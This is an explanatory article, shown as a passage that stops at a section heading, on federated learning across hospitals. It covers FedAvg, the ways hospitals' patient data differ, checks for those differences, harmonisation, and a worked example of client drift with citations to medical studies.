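# Federated learning across hospitals: differing patient data, robustness, and rare or borderline cases

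## How hospitals train one model without pooling patient records

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with the institutions that collected them. Each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own patients' scans, slides or records, then sends the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into one model. Researchers have tried the method for outlining tumours in brain scans, analysing thyroid nodules in ultrasound images, predicting the risk of death after a heart procedure, and many other tasks for which one institution has too few patients.

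The main difficulty is that hospitals treat different patients, use different scanners and keep records differently, and their doctors do not always agree on where one diagnosis ends and another begins. A shared model can therefore work better at some hospitals than at others. It can also do badly on diseases that few hospitals have seen and on findings that fall between two diagnoses.

### Why the records stay where they are

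Diagnostic models need many varied examples. The United States had more than two million new cancer cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, had only about a tenth of them (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). For a rare disease, perhaps no single hospital sees enough patients to build an accurate model.

The simplest option would be pooled training, in which the hospitals copy their records to one place and someone trains a model there. Ellrott and colleagues give three practical reasons why this is often infeasible. The host has to pay for everyone's storage and computing. The hospitals have to negotiate many data-sharing agreements, which takes time. The pooled data is also a single point of failure, because one break-in exposes the patients of every hospital.

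Privacy law also makes it hard to pool patient records, even with the names removed. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, explains how the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to such records. Hospitals usually pseudonymise health data by removing names and addresses but keeping a key that links each record to its patient, because doctors must be able to update the record and patients must be able to see it. For anyone with reasonable access to that key, the record generally remains personal data. Full anonymisation would take the data outside the regulation, but it is often impractical because doctors and patients still need that link. Anonymising images can also mean altering the raw data, for example by masking the face in a scan, as Ciupek, Malawski and Pieciak (2025) note in *Federated Learning*, a review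 of the method in medical imaging.

Federated learning avoids copying patient records, but most of the legal duties remain. In Jacquemin's analysis, hospitals that decide together why and how to process the data may be joint controllers, who share legal responsibility for it, and they will probably still have to carry out impact assessments. Recent legal reviewers have argued that local models and updates will often count as personal data too. Researchers have shown that updates can carry traces of the training records, which is a particular worry with small datasets and rare diseases. The CVDLINK project, for example, keeps raw patient data on the hospitals' own servers, but its partners still had to draw up a formal joint controller agreement (*Building trustworthy AI for cardiovascular health*, 2026).

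### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, where a very large number of devices each have little data and an unreliable connection. A hospital federation typically has between two and a few dozen participants, each with many cases, and usually all of them take part in every round of training. The technical literature calls a participant a client. In medicine, a participant is a hospital or another institution, or a site for short.

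Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current shared model to every site. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written together as w.
2. Each site trains the model on its own cases. It runs a small batch of cases through the model, measures the error with a loss function, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this for one or more passes through its data.
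3. Each site returns its altered parameters. Those from site k are wₖ.
4. The server averages what it has received, parameter by parameter, and the result becomes the shared model for the next round.

If site k has nₖ cases and all sites together have n, the averaging formula is

w(new) = Σₖ pₖ wₖ, with pₖ = nₖ / n.

Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 cases, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the hospitals return values of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.90 for one parameter, its new value is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.51. The smallest hospital's value was very different from the other two but had little effect on the result.

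The rounds serve to minimise a single quantity, the objective:

F(w) = Σₖ pₖ Fₖ(w),

where Fₖ(w) is the average loss of the model w on the cases of site k. With weights proportional to the number of cases, F(w) is exactly the average loss over all patients, as though their records lay in one place. FedAvg and pooled training therefore aim at the same target, and differ in how they try to reach it. The weights are also a choice. A federation could give every hospital the same weight, in which case the parameter above would become 0.60 and each patient of the small hospital would count for more than each patient of the large one.

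The justification for averaging parameters starts from a special case in which every site takes only one training step per round, using all its data and a step size η. Each site's model is then wₖ = w − η∇Fₖ(w), where ∇Fₖ is the gradient, the direction in which the site's loss rises fastest. The weighted average of these models is w − η Σₖ pₖ∇Fₖ(w), which equals w − η∇F(w), the result of one step of pooled training. Training this way takes many rounds because every small step needs a full exchange with the server. FedAvg lets each site take many steps before it reports back, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments. However, the equality no longer holds when sites take several steps. After the first step, each site is working from a slightly different model, and each model can move towards the optimum for its own site's data and away from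 the others, a problem known as client drift.

The common starting point in step 1 is important. McMahan and colleagues trained two small models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own set of 600 images. Averaging the models gave a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. However, both sets were random samples from one collection, so the experiment has little bearing on hospitals whose patients differ.

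A hospital with more cases has more weight in the average and also takes more training steps per round. A site with nₖ cases that makes E passes through its data in batches of B takes E × nₖ / B steps per round. With one pass and batches of 50, the hospital with 6,000 cases takes 120 steps and the one with 1,000 takes 20. The larger hospital's model therefore has more steps in which it can move away from the shared model.

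### How one hospital's data differ from another's

If patients were assigned to hospitals at random, each hospital's loss Fₖ would on average equal the overall loss F. The data would then be independent and identically distributed (IID), and each hospital would hold a small random sample of the same population. When the data are non-IID, Fₖ can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of F. Medical data are almost always non-IID because patients do not choose hospitals at random.

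The term covers several quite different situations. A survey of the whole field, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), separates them with some elementary probability. Let x be the input, such as a scan or a set of laboratory values, and y the label, such as a diagnosis. The data of site k follow a joint distribution Pₖ(x, y), which factorises in two ways:

Pₖ(x, y) = Pₖ(y) Pₖ(x | y) = Pₖ(x) Pₖ(y | x).

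Each factor can vary from site to site while its partner stays the same.

**Label skew** means that Pₖ(y), how common each diagnosis is, differs between hospitals. A cancer centre whose patients are referred by other hospitals with suspicious breast lumps will find a much larger share of lumps malignant than a screening clinic does, even if a malignant lump looks the same in both places.

**Feature shift** is a difference in how the inputs look. Two ultrasound machines with different frequency and gain settings produce different pictures of the same lump. Differences between patients can also cause it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (2024) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in average body mass index, a risk factor for diabetes. *FedBN* (2021), which introduced a training method for feature shift, uses the term both when Pₖ(x) varies while P(y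 | x) stays fixed and when Pₖ(x | y) varies while P(y) stays fixed.

**Concept shift** is a difference between hospitals in Pₖ(y | x), so the same input receives a different label, or the label stands for a different outcome. Pathologists at one hospital may call a slide cancer while those at another call the same slide a precursor. One hospital may record a readmission only when the patient returns to its own wards, while another also counts returns elsewhere. Papers use the term differently. The *FedBN* paper uses "concept shift" for a varying Pₖ(x | y), which the 2019 survey calls "concept drift".

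**Unequal site size** refers only to differences in the amount of data. The hospitals with 6,000 and 1,000 cases could have the same kinds of patients and still influence the model very unequally.

If P(y | x), the probability of a label given the patient data, is the same at every hospital, a single model that learns it can in principle be right at all of them, however much their scanners vary. This is not possible under concept shift, where hospitals label the same data differently. If two hospitals give the same slide different labels, a shared model's answer will be wrong by the standards of at least one of them, and training on more data will not fix this. Either the hospitals agree on a definition or each needs a personalised model, which is partly shared and partly fitted to one site.

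Real hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. In the body-mass example, the hospital with the heavier patients will presumably also have more diabetes, so feature shift comes with label skew. The differences can also change over time, for instance when a hospital replaces a scanner. Most experiments simplify this by splitting one existing dataset among simulated sites, usually so that the mix of labels differs. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* notes that an artificial split cannot fully reproduce real sites, which differ at once in their scanners, their patients' ages, their cancer rates and the habits of the people reading the scans. Results from simulated sites are useful for comparing algorithms under controlled conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of what will happen between actual hospitals.

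### Rare cases, borderline cases and robustness

Shared models are especially prone to errors on rare and borderline cases, which the literature does not always distinguish. A rare case involves a disease, finding or patient group with few examples in the whole federation. A borderline case falls near the line between two diagnoses, where a small change in the model, or a different reader, changes the answer. The term "boundary case" covers both.

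Rare cases are not necessarily borderline. A rare tumour may look like nothing else and be easy to recognise for anyone who has seen a few, while borderline cases can be very common. In prostate cancer, doctors use the Gleason score to separate slow-growing tumours, which they typically only observe, from those that need prompt treatment. Shi, Li and Cai (2026) point out in *Federated learning in cancer imaging* that different physicians may diagnose the same patient differently. Collecting more examples is the natural remedy for rarity, but a borderline case may stay unsettled after thousands of examples because the experts who supply the labels disagree. A disease is also not rare in this sense just because most hospitals have no cases of it. If one specialist hospital has a thousand cases and the others have none, the federation has plenty of examples, but it also has label skew because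 they are all at one site.

Researchers also use "boundary" to mean a tumour's outline in segmentation, the task of marking which parts of an image belong to a tumour or an organ. Of the 154 research papers that Ciupek and colleagues examined, 46 dealt with segmentation and 68 with classification, the task of naming the diagnosis. Segmentation models also face rare cases, such as unusual tumour types, and accurately outlining an ordinary tumour doesn't show how well a model handles them.

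"Robust" can mean that a finished model stays accurate on new patients and at new hospitals, or that training withstands bad contributions, whether a site mixes up its labels by accident or sends harmful updates on purpose. McMahan and colleagues called FedAvg robust to unbalanced and non-IID data, meaning that training still worked when the participants' data were uneven. They did not address participants that send corrupted updates, which they considered outside the scope of their paper. Plain averaging offers no protection against such updates. In the earlier example, if the smallest hospital returned 1,000 instead of 0.90 for that parameter, the average would jump from 0.51 to just over 100, even though that hospital's weight is only one tenth.

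### How researchers score the models

Five measures recur in the studies.

- The Dice score compares a predicted outline with a reference outline: it is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their two areas, so 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model clears.
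- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk: of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be very misleading when a disease is uncommon. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe a test of models for an inherited heart-muscle disease in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*. In the test group, 0.5% of people had the disease. A model that predicted no disease for everyone in that group would be right 99.5% of the time but miss every case, giving it a sensitivity of zero.

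AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it stays the same when a model moves to a hospital where the disease presents the same way but is half as common. The predicted risks will then be too high, and only a calibration check will reveal the error. Only two of the 22 cardiovascular studies that Li and colleagues reviewed explicitly reported calibration.

### Hospital use in 2026

Federated learning is widely studied but still little used in hospitals. Shi and colleagues found 68 studies of cancer imaging published between January 2019 and August 2026. Only six trained the model across truly separate sites, and twelve tested it on outside data. The cardiovascular literature looks somewhat better, with nine of the 22 studies in Li and colleagues' review using real data from several sites. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review covering medicine more widely,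 found that 13% of studies reported real-world clinical deployment. The three reviews count different things, so their figures are not comparable, but in each of them most of the evidence comes from work that had not reached hospital use.

Several current projects are trying to close that gap. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, ran FedAvg between the university hospitals of Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, with a server in Darmstadt and every machine behind its institution's firewall. The model outlined tissue on microscope slides of breast and colorectal cancer. The researchers had placed slides from public collections at the hospitals, so this was chiefly a test of the network and the software, and the colorectal part had only 12 training cases. Training went at the pace of the slowest site, and one site's wireless connection at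 times fell to 30 megabits per second. The average Dice score on the breast slides was 0.764, with a range from 0.661 in Cologne to 0.854 in Leipzig. Work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology is also at the feasibility stage. Researchers there have shown that hospitals can jointly train models that generate artificial CT images of the head and neck for planning radiotherapy, according to idw's *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026).

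DataTools4Heart, an EU-funded cardiology project, has moved on to real patient records. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reported in September 2026 that seven hospitals in the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, the Czech Republic and Romania are testing the project's platform. The project has to extract information from structured records and from clinical notes in several languages. Missing entries and inconsistent coding have already created work for its engineers, who have changed the data-import software to catch coding errors earlier and are comparing several ways of handling missing values.

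## Finding out how the hospitals' data differ before training

The right remedy depends on how the hospitals' data differ, so someone planning a federation needs to find this out before choosing a training method, and without opening the hospitals' records. Differences in labels are the hardest to detect. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) notes that label quality can vary with the expertise of the people who assign the labels. Developers who cannot see the training data have little chance of noticing this.

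### A survey that leaves the records in place

Most of the survey can be a script that each hospital runs on its own computers and that returns only summaries. The last check in the table also needs doctors' time.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases per diagnosis | Label skew, unequal site size, diseases that only one site sees | Whether the sites use a diagnosis in the same way |
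| Means, spreads and histograms of the inputs | Feature shift | Unusual combinations of inputs, all labelling differences |
| List of scanners and protocols, with dates | Likely causes of feature shift, including changes over time | Whether the equipment affects the images enough to matter |
| Share of missing values for each variable | Differences in record-keeping and in ordering tests | Why a value is missing |
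| The same simple regression, fitted at each site | Possible concept shift | The cause of a difference |
| One set of cases that every site labels | Disagreement about labels | Outcomes that come from the record, such as readmission |

Counting cases is the easiest check, though a hospital may have to report very small counts as a range, because a count of one can identify a patient with a rare disease. But label counts alone cannot reveal concept shift, where hospitals give the same kind of slide different labels. Suppose two hospitals each diagnose cancer on 20 of every 100 slides. The first has 10 clear cancers and 10 borderline slides, and its pathologists call all of them cancer. The second has 20 clear cancers and 10 borderline slides, and its pathologists call the borderline ones benign.

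A common summary for numerical inputs is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two hospitals' means divided by their typical standard deviation. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues studied intensive-care patients from three US health systems in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026). The mean age was 56.8 at the University of Chicago and 63.2 at Northwestern Medicine, with standard deviations of about 18 years, so the standardised difference is 0.36. *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning of Latent Patient Representations from Multi-Institutional EHRs* (2026) compared four hospitals in pairs and reported average standardised differences above 0.2 for both age and sex, which the researchers took as a sign that the populations differ.

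To show how their data differ, the hospitals have to report summaries of the data separately. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) suggests secure aggregation for the statistics that a federation needs to put its inputs on one scale. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the combined total, which keeps each hospital's figures private but also hides which hospital is unusual.

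A list of each hospital's scanners suggests where the images may differ, and histograms of the images show whether they do. *FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of seven public medical datasets, each divided by where the data came from. Breast slides from two Dutch hospitals had strongly different colours, but lung CT scans from four manufacturers' scanners had much the same distribution of brightness. In the skin-lesion dataset, one hospital had used three imaging systems over the years, so the researchers treated it as three sites.

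Hospitals need to know why values are missing, as well as how many. *Statistical methods to harmonize electronic health record data across healthcare systems* (Shi, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares diabetes patients at Kaiser Permanente's systems in Washington and the Northwest. HbA1c, the standard blood test for long-term sugar control, was missing for 42% of patients in Washington and 5% in the Northwest. One reason is that the Washington records leave out tests ordered at outside clinics. Elsewhere, a missing test may mean that the doctor saw no need for it, which is useful information about the patient. A model trained on both kinds of hospital could easily treat these two kinds of missing value as the same.

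A regression fitted separately at each hospital comes closer to the relation between inputs and outcome. Each site returns its coefficients with their margins of error, and the coordinator compares them. Label skew by itself should change only the intercept. If patients with a given outcome look the same everywhere, Bayes' rule gives

odds of the outcome given x = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)],

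and only the last factor differs between hospitals. With 18% positive outcomes it is 0.22 and with 46% it is 0.85, so the same record carries 3.9 times higher odds at the second hospital, whatever it contains. Coefficients that differ in size or sign point to something more than label skew.

Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, found such differences among four hospitals in one Boston health system. Based on their regression coefficients, a stay ten days longer was associated with about 17% lower odds of readmission within 30 days at Massachusetts General Hospital, but about 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's. The researchers then gave more weight to patients who resembled those at the hospital where the model would be used. This should help if only the inputs differ, but it did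 not. The result is consistent with concept shift, but the evidence is weak. At three of the four hospitals, the regressions had an AUC of no more than 0.6, so important predictors were probably missing. A more flexible model trained at McLean Hospital also ranked Massachusetts General's patients by risk almost as well as that hospital's own model did.

Hospitals can also exchange trained models and test each one on their own patients. Burkhart and colleagues did this with LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method, and the average AUC fell from 0.793 at the health system that had trained the model to 0.715 at the others. A fall like this shows that the differences in data matter for the task, but it doesn't show which differences are responsible. The size of the fall also depends on the model. For a transformer that had first learned to predict the next event in a patient's record, AUC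 fell by only 0.025.

Only the shared set of cases shows whether hospitals label identical inputs the same way. The hospitals must be legally allowed to share these cases, which could come from a public collection. The set should include many borderline cases, since readers will mostly agree on the rest. Where labels come from patient records, the closest equivalent is to compare the hospitals' written definitions of the outcome and the code that extracts it.

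### A distance between label distributions

Researchers often condense label skew into one number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sites with label distributions P and Q, let M be the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / M(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible labels. Take two sites with 18% and 46% positive outcomes. M is then 32% positive and 68% negative, and

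KL(P ‖ M) = 0.18 ln(0.18/0.32) + 0.82 ln(0.82/0.68) ≈ 0.050

KL(Q ‖ M) = 0.46 ln(0.46/0.32) + 0.54 ln(0.54/0.68) ≈ 0.042

JSD ≈ (0.050 + 0.042) / 2 = 0.046.

The scale runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.69) for sites with no label in common. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1 and the same two sites score 0.067, so a published value is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the base.

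*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) reports an average label divergence of 0.098, a maximum mean discrepancy of 0.156 and a Gini index of 0.235 across its simulated hospitals. Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between distributions of inputs, and the Gini index measures how unequal the hospitals are in size. The three figures are on different scales, and none of them would show whether hospitals label the same input differently.

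### Five intensive-care databases

*Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* (Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues, 2026) describes its sites in unusual detail. The aim was to predict when a patient can manage with less help from a ventilator. Doctors gradually lower the pressure the machine keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath, and the model predicted from 39 measurements over the previous 24 hours whether a reduction would last. The data covered 24,521 patients and 223,277 reductions in five databases, one of which combines 208 US hospitals.

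| Database | Lasting reductions | AUC, local model | AUC, pooled model | AUC, federated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (208 US hospitals) | 35% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 46% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Augsburg | 40% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| HiRID (Bern) | 18% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The share of lasting reductions ranged from 18% to 46% across hospitals, which is clearly label skew. The records also differed in how complete they were. Albumin, a blood protein, was missing from 42% of the entries in Boston and 99% in the multi-hospital US database. Bern's monitors stored vital signs every two to five minutes, while other hospitals relied much more on staff to chart them.

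Cleaning the data changed how the hospitals differed. The researchers discarded every episode with fewer than 30% of its values present, which removed 7% of the episodes in Amsterdam and 87% in Bern. Bern had started with so many episodes that it still supplied 57% of the final dataset. Its share of lasting reductions also rose, from 11% before the filter to 18% after it. A survey of the raw records would therefore not have matched the data used for training, so the counts are worth repeating after each cleaning step.

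The researchers also suspected concept shift, because the links between single measurements and the outcome varied across databases, but they did not test for it. The suspicion is reasonable. Some hospitals recorded the ventilator pressure mainly when someone changed the setting, so the outcome depended on charting habits. The study also included patients in palliative care, whose doctors may lower the pressure for reasons unrelated to recovery. Because all five datasets were on one computer, the researchers could have fitted one model with the same coefficients at every site and another with coefficients that varied by site, then compared the two on patients held back from training.

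The study's main figures, an AUC of 0.81 for pooled training and 0.74 for federated training, exaggerate the gap because they were calculated differently. The pooled figure comes from ranking the test patients of all five databases together, so a model can score higher by identifying which database a patient belongs to. The federated figure is the average of five separate scores. Pooled training scores 0.77 when averaged the same way.

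The pooled model scored within 0.01 of the local model at every site. This is some evidence against strong concept shift, which should have made a single model clearly worse than five separate ones. But decision trees can split on a database's pattern of missing values and so apply different rules to its patients, which would hide the shift.

The federated model did worse than the local one at every site, by 0.01 in Amsterdam and 0.05 in Boston. The researchers gathered the sites' decision trees into one large collection instead of averaging parameters, so the gap is weak evidence about FedAvg. The label counts would not have predicted where the models performed poorly. All three models did worst in Augsburg, where the two outcomes were fairly balanced, and much better in Bern and Amsterdam, where lasting reductions were uncommon.

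### Simulated hospitals and real ones

Most experiments use simulated hospitals because few researchers can use the records of several real ones, and most of the popular test datasets were not made for federated learning, as Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*. Researchers usually divide a dataset among the simulated hospitals using the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. *On the Impact of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Environments* (2024) applies a version of this method to healthcare networks. For each diagnosis, the researcher draws one share per simulated hospital and assigns the cases in those proportions.

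The parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. With K hospitals and the same α for each, the average share is 1/K and its standard deviation is

√[(K − 1) / (K²(Kα + 1))].

When a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α is used to split the cases of each diagnosis among four hospitals, each hospital receives 25% of them on average. The standard deviation of that share is 2 percentage points when α is 100, 19 points when α is 1 and 37 points when α is 0.1. When α is 0.1, one hospital often receives nearly all the cases of a diagnosis. Other researchers instead draw a mix of diagnoses for each hospital, and the same α then produces a different amount of skew, so a paper has to report the procedure as well as α.

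This method creates label skew and little else. Each simulated hospital's melanomas are a random sample from one collection, with the same mix of cameras and the same people assigning the labels. Ghanta (2025), in *Federated proximal learning with data augmentation for brain tumor classification*, made a similar split by hand. One "hospital" received 1,021 training images of glioma and 100 of each other class, the next received mostly meningiomas, and so on. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between those two sites is about 0.33, seven times the widest gap in the ventilator study. Yet all the images came from the same pool, so the scanners and labelling did not differ systematically between the sites.

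In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) measured what such splits leave out. They divided a collection of everyday photographs among ten sites, once by label with α = 0.1 and once by grouping images that a pretrained vision model judged similar. The sites' labels differed by similar amounts in the two splits (divergences of 0.57 and 0.66), but their inputs were about 18 times further apart in the second. Compared with a random split, FedAvg lost 3 percentage points of accuracy under the first and 10 under the second. The ranking of training methods also changed. However, the second split grouped the photographs mostly by subject, and the researchers had no evidence that it reproduced differences between cameras or sensors.

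They also measured *FLamby*'s skin-lesion data, divided by imaging system, and found an average label divergence of 0.115. That is far below the 0.57 that α = 0.1 typically gives on photographs, though the datasets have very different numbers of classes. On handwritten digits, *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) found that splitting the data by label made the sites' label counts differ more than splitting by writer did, but the drop in accuracy on sites left out of training was much smaller. A simulation that splits data by label can therefore exaggerate label skew while underestimating how badly a model will do at a new hospital.

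Natural splits, which follow the real origin of the data, avoid much of this, but researchers still have to choose which hospitals to include. Cyffers and colleagues had kidney scans from 79 hospitals and kept only the hospitals with at least ten training cases, which left six hospitals and 96 of 210 patients. Tertulino and colleagues required at least 100 deaths per hospital, which left 49 of 207 hospitals. Such thresholds make training and testing practical, but they exclude small hospitals, where a shared model might help most.

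Dividing one hospital by department is a poor substitute for using data from separate hospitals. When Tertulino and colleagues split a Boston hospital into 12 care units, the emergency department held 79% of the stays, and mortality ranged from 0.3% to 20.3% across units. In their data from 49 separate hospitals, the largest hospital held 5.5% of the stays, and mortality ranged from 5.3% to 17.5% across hospitals.

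Newer work still relies heavily on simulation. *Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from five medical datasets that combine several types of data, such as X-rays with written reports. Only the brain-tumour scans are split by the real centres they came from, of which there are five. *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data* (Manjah, Remacle and colleagues) presents software for hospitals with standardised records, but the software has so far been tested only on synthetic patients and on one hospital's data, split with α at 0.7 and 2.

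### What harmonisation removes

Harmonisation converts the hospitals' data to a common form before training. For health records this usually means a common data model, which is a shared set of tables, codes and units. The ventilator researchers used the best-known one, the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) model. They gave each measurement the same code everywhere and converted temperatures to Celsius and blood pressures to millimetres of mercury. This helps because a model cannot learn from a column that means different things at different sites. But harmonisation cannot fill in results for tests that nobody ordered, and it does not change the differences in patients and treatment between hospitals. Burkhart and colleagues' three health systems had also adopted a common format, and experts had mapped the data to it, but the AUC of the LightGBM models still fell by 0.08 when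 they were moved to another system.

Hospitals that share a coding standard can still mean different things by the same code. Shi, Zhai and colleagues studied two health systems that used the same data model and coding standards, and whose patients were similar in age and rates of chronic disease. After adjusting for age, sex, insulin use and other illnesses, they found that the systems used 13% of 65,935 codes at significantly different rates. About one code in ten differed more than fivefold. Billing incentives can lead one system to code in more detail, and two systems may prefer different codes for the same condition. Hospitals also convert their records in different ways. According to *Adoption of the OMOP CDM for Cancer Research using Real-world Data*, restrictive software licences often prevent them from sharing their conversion programs, so each team writes its own.

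Buying every hospital the same scanner is unrealistic, so federations adjust the images instead. Cyffers and colleagues cut off extreme brightness values in the kidney scans, put the rest on one scale and resampled every scan to the same spacing between points. Stain normalisation evens out colour differences between microscope slides. These adjustments can't recover detail that a scanner never captured, and they don't change the labels.

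ComBat is a statistical method that estimates how far each site shifts and stretches the measurements taken from images, then reverses the effect. *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* describes a test on brain scans in which a classifier predicted the site from the measurements. The classifier's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, fell from 95% to 23% after the correction. Among patients with bipolar disorder, some differences between sites remained in grey matter volume and cortical thickness.

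The remaining differences may exist because the hospitals treated different patients, not because the correction failed. If one hospital's patients are sicker, their measurements should differ, and a correction strong enough to make the sites indistinguishable could remove some signs of disease along with the scanner effects. One safeguard is to check that known relations, such as the thinning of the cortex with age, are still present after the correction.

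## Why averaging separately trained models can lose accuracy

FedAvg is the usual starting point for training. Ciupek and colleagues found it in common use for every type of medical image and every task they reviewed. Its weakness is client drift, which arises because hospitals take many local training steps between averaging rounds. Averaging does little harm when the hospitals' data are alike, but when the data differ, the average can settle on the wrong parameters and stay there however long training lasts.

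### Two hospitals and one parameter

A model with a single parameter w can show the problem. Suppose hospital A's loss is ½w² and hospital B's loss is 5(w − 1)². A's loss is lowest at w = 0 and B's at w = 1. B's loss has ten times the curvature, so moving w a given distance from a hospital's best value raises the loss ten times as much at B as at A.

If the hospitals have equal weight, the objective is the average of the two losses, and its slope is ½[w + 10(w − 1)]. The slope is zero at w = 10/11 ≈ 0.909, the value pooled training would find.

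Now let the hospitals run FedAvg with a learning rate of 0.05. Each local step at A subtracts 0.05w, which multiplies w by 0.95. Each local step at B subtracts 0.05 × 10(w − 1), which halves the distance between w and 1. After K local steps,

A returns aw, with a = 0.95^K,

B returns 1 + b(w − 1), with b = 0.5^K,

and the server averages them:

w(new) = ½[aw + 1 − b + bw].

Training settles where a round no longer changes w. Setting w(new) = w gives w(2 − a − b) = 1 − b, so

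w = (1 − b) / (2 − a − b).

| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss | Rounds to cover 99% of the way there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.413 | 0.041 | 0.227 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.713 | 0.254 | 0.411 | 0.333 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 0.126 | 1.243 | 0.684 | 1 |

More local steps bring the model to its final value in fewer rounds, but that value is worse. If both hospitals start at the best value, 0.909, one local step moves A down by 0.045 and B up by 0.045, so the average doesn't change. Ten steps move A down by 0.365 but B up by only 0.091, because B has practically reached its own optimum. The average is now 0.772, and later rounds bring it down to 0.713. With 100 steps, A and B finish almost exactly at their own optima, 0 and 1, so the server's average is about 0.5.

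Drift also changes who benefits. From the first row to the last, A's loss falls by more than two thirds while B's rises thirtyfold. Someone who saw only A's scores would think the extra local training had helped.

Nothing in this example is random, so larger batches would not fix the problem. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, prove that for a broad class of losses, FedAvg with a fixed learning rate and several local steps also generally settles away from the shared optimum, even if every site computes its gradients exactly.

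### Drift and real disagreement

Even at w = 0.909, the average loss is 0.227, although each hospital could reach zero with its own value of w. This loss arises because the two hospitals have different best values but must share one, and pooling their data would not reduce it. With ten local steps the loss is 0.333, so drift adds 0.105. With 100 steps, it adds 0.457.

Drift is an error caused by the training procedure, so the hospitals can correct it by training differently. If w settles at 0.713 and the hospitals then switch to one local step per round, ten more rounds bring w to 0.901. Changing the training procedure in this way will not remove the other 0.227. To remove it, the hospitals would need to use different values of w, as in a personalised model, or resolve whatever makes their data disagree.

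*MedFL-Stress* (2026) reports an experiment on brain-tumour scans that also makes it possible to separate the loss caused by federated training from the gap already present with pooled training. It divided 314 training cases from one collection among four simulated hospitals and changed the appearance of each hospital's scans in a different, fixed way. With pooled training, the average Dice score was about 0.66 and the weakest hospital scored about 0.62. With FedAvg, the average was 0.64 and the weakest hospital scored 0.59. Federated training therefore lowered the weakest hospital's score by 0.03, but that hospital was already nearly 0.04 below the average with pooled training. The average fell by only 0.019, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the weakest hospital's shortfall. Labelling did not differ between the simulated hospitals, so the gap under pooled training must come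 from how their images looked.

Drift biases the result only when the hospitals' losses differ in both curvature and optimum. If A and B had equally curved losses, a would equal b and the formula would give ½ for any number of local steps, which is the right answer. If they had the same optimum, FedAvg would settle there whatever the curvatures. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, derive the general formula for losses of this shape, with any number of sites and parameters, and show that the bias is small if either the optima or the curvatures are similar.

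In linear regression, the curvature depends on the inputs, and the optimum depends on how the inputs relate to the label. Feature shift makes the curvatures differ and concept shift makes the optima differ, so FedAvg settles in the wrong place only if both shifts are present. This is somewhat reassuring for hospitals that differ only in their scanners or their patients' ages, but it assumes that a linear model is right. If risk rises slowly until age 60 and steeply afterwards, the best straight line for a hospital with young patients differs from the best line for one with old patients, even though the true relation is the same at both.

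### What the theory guarantees

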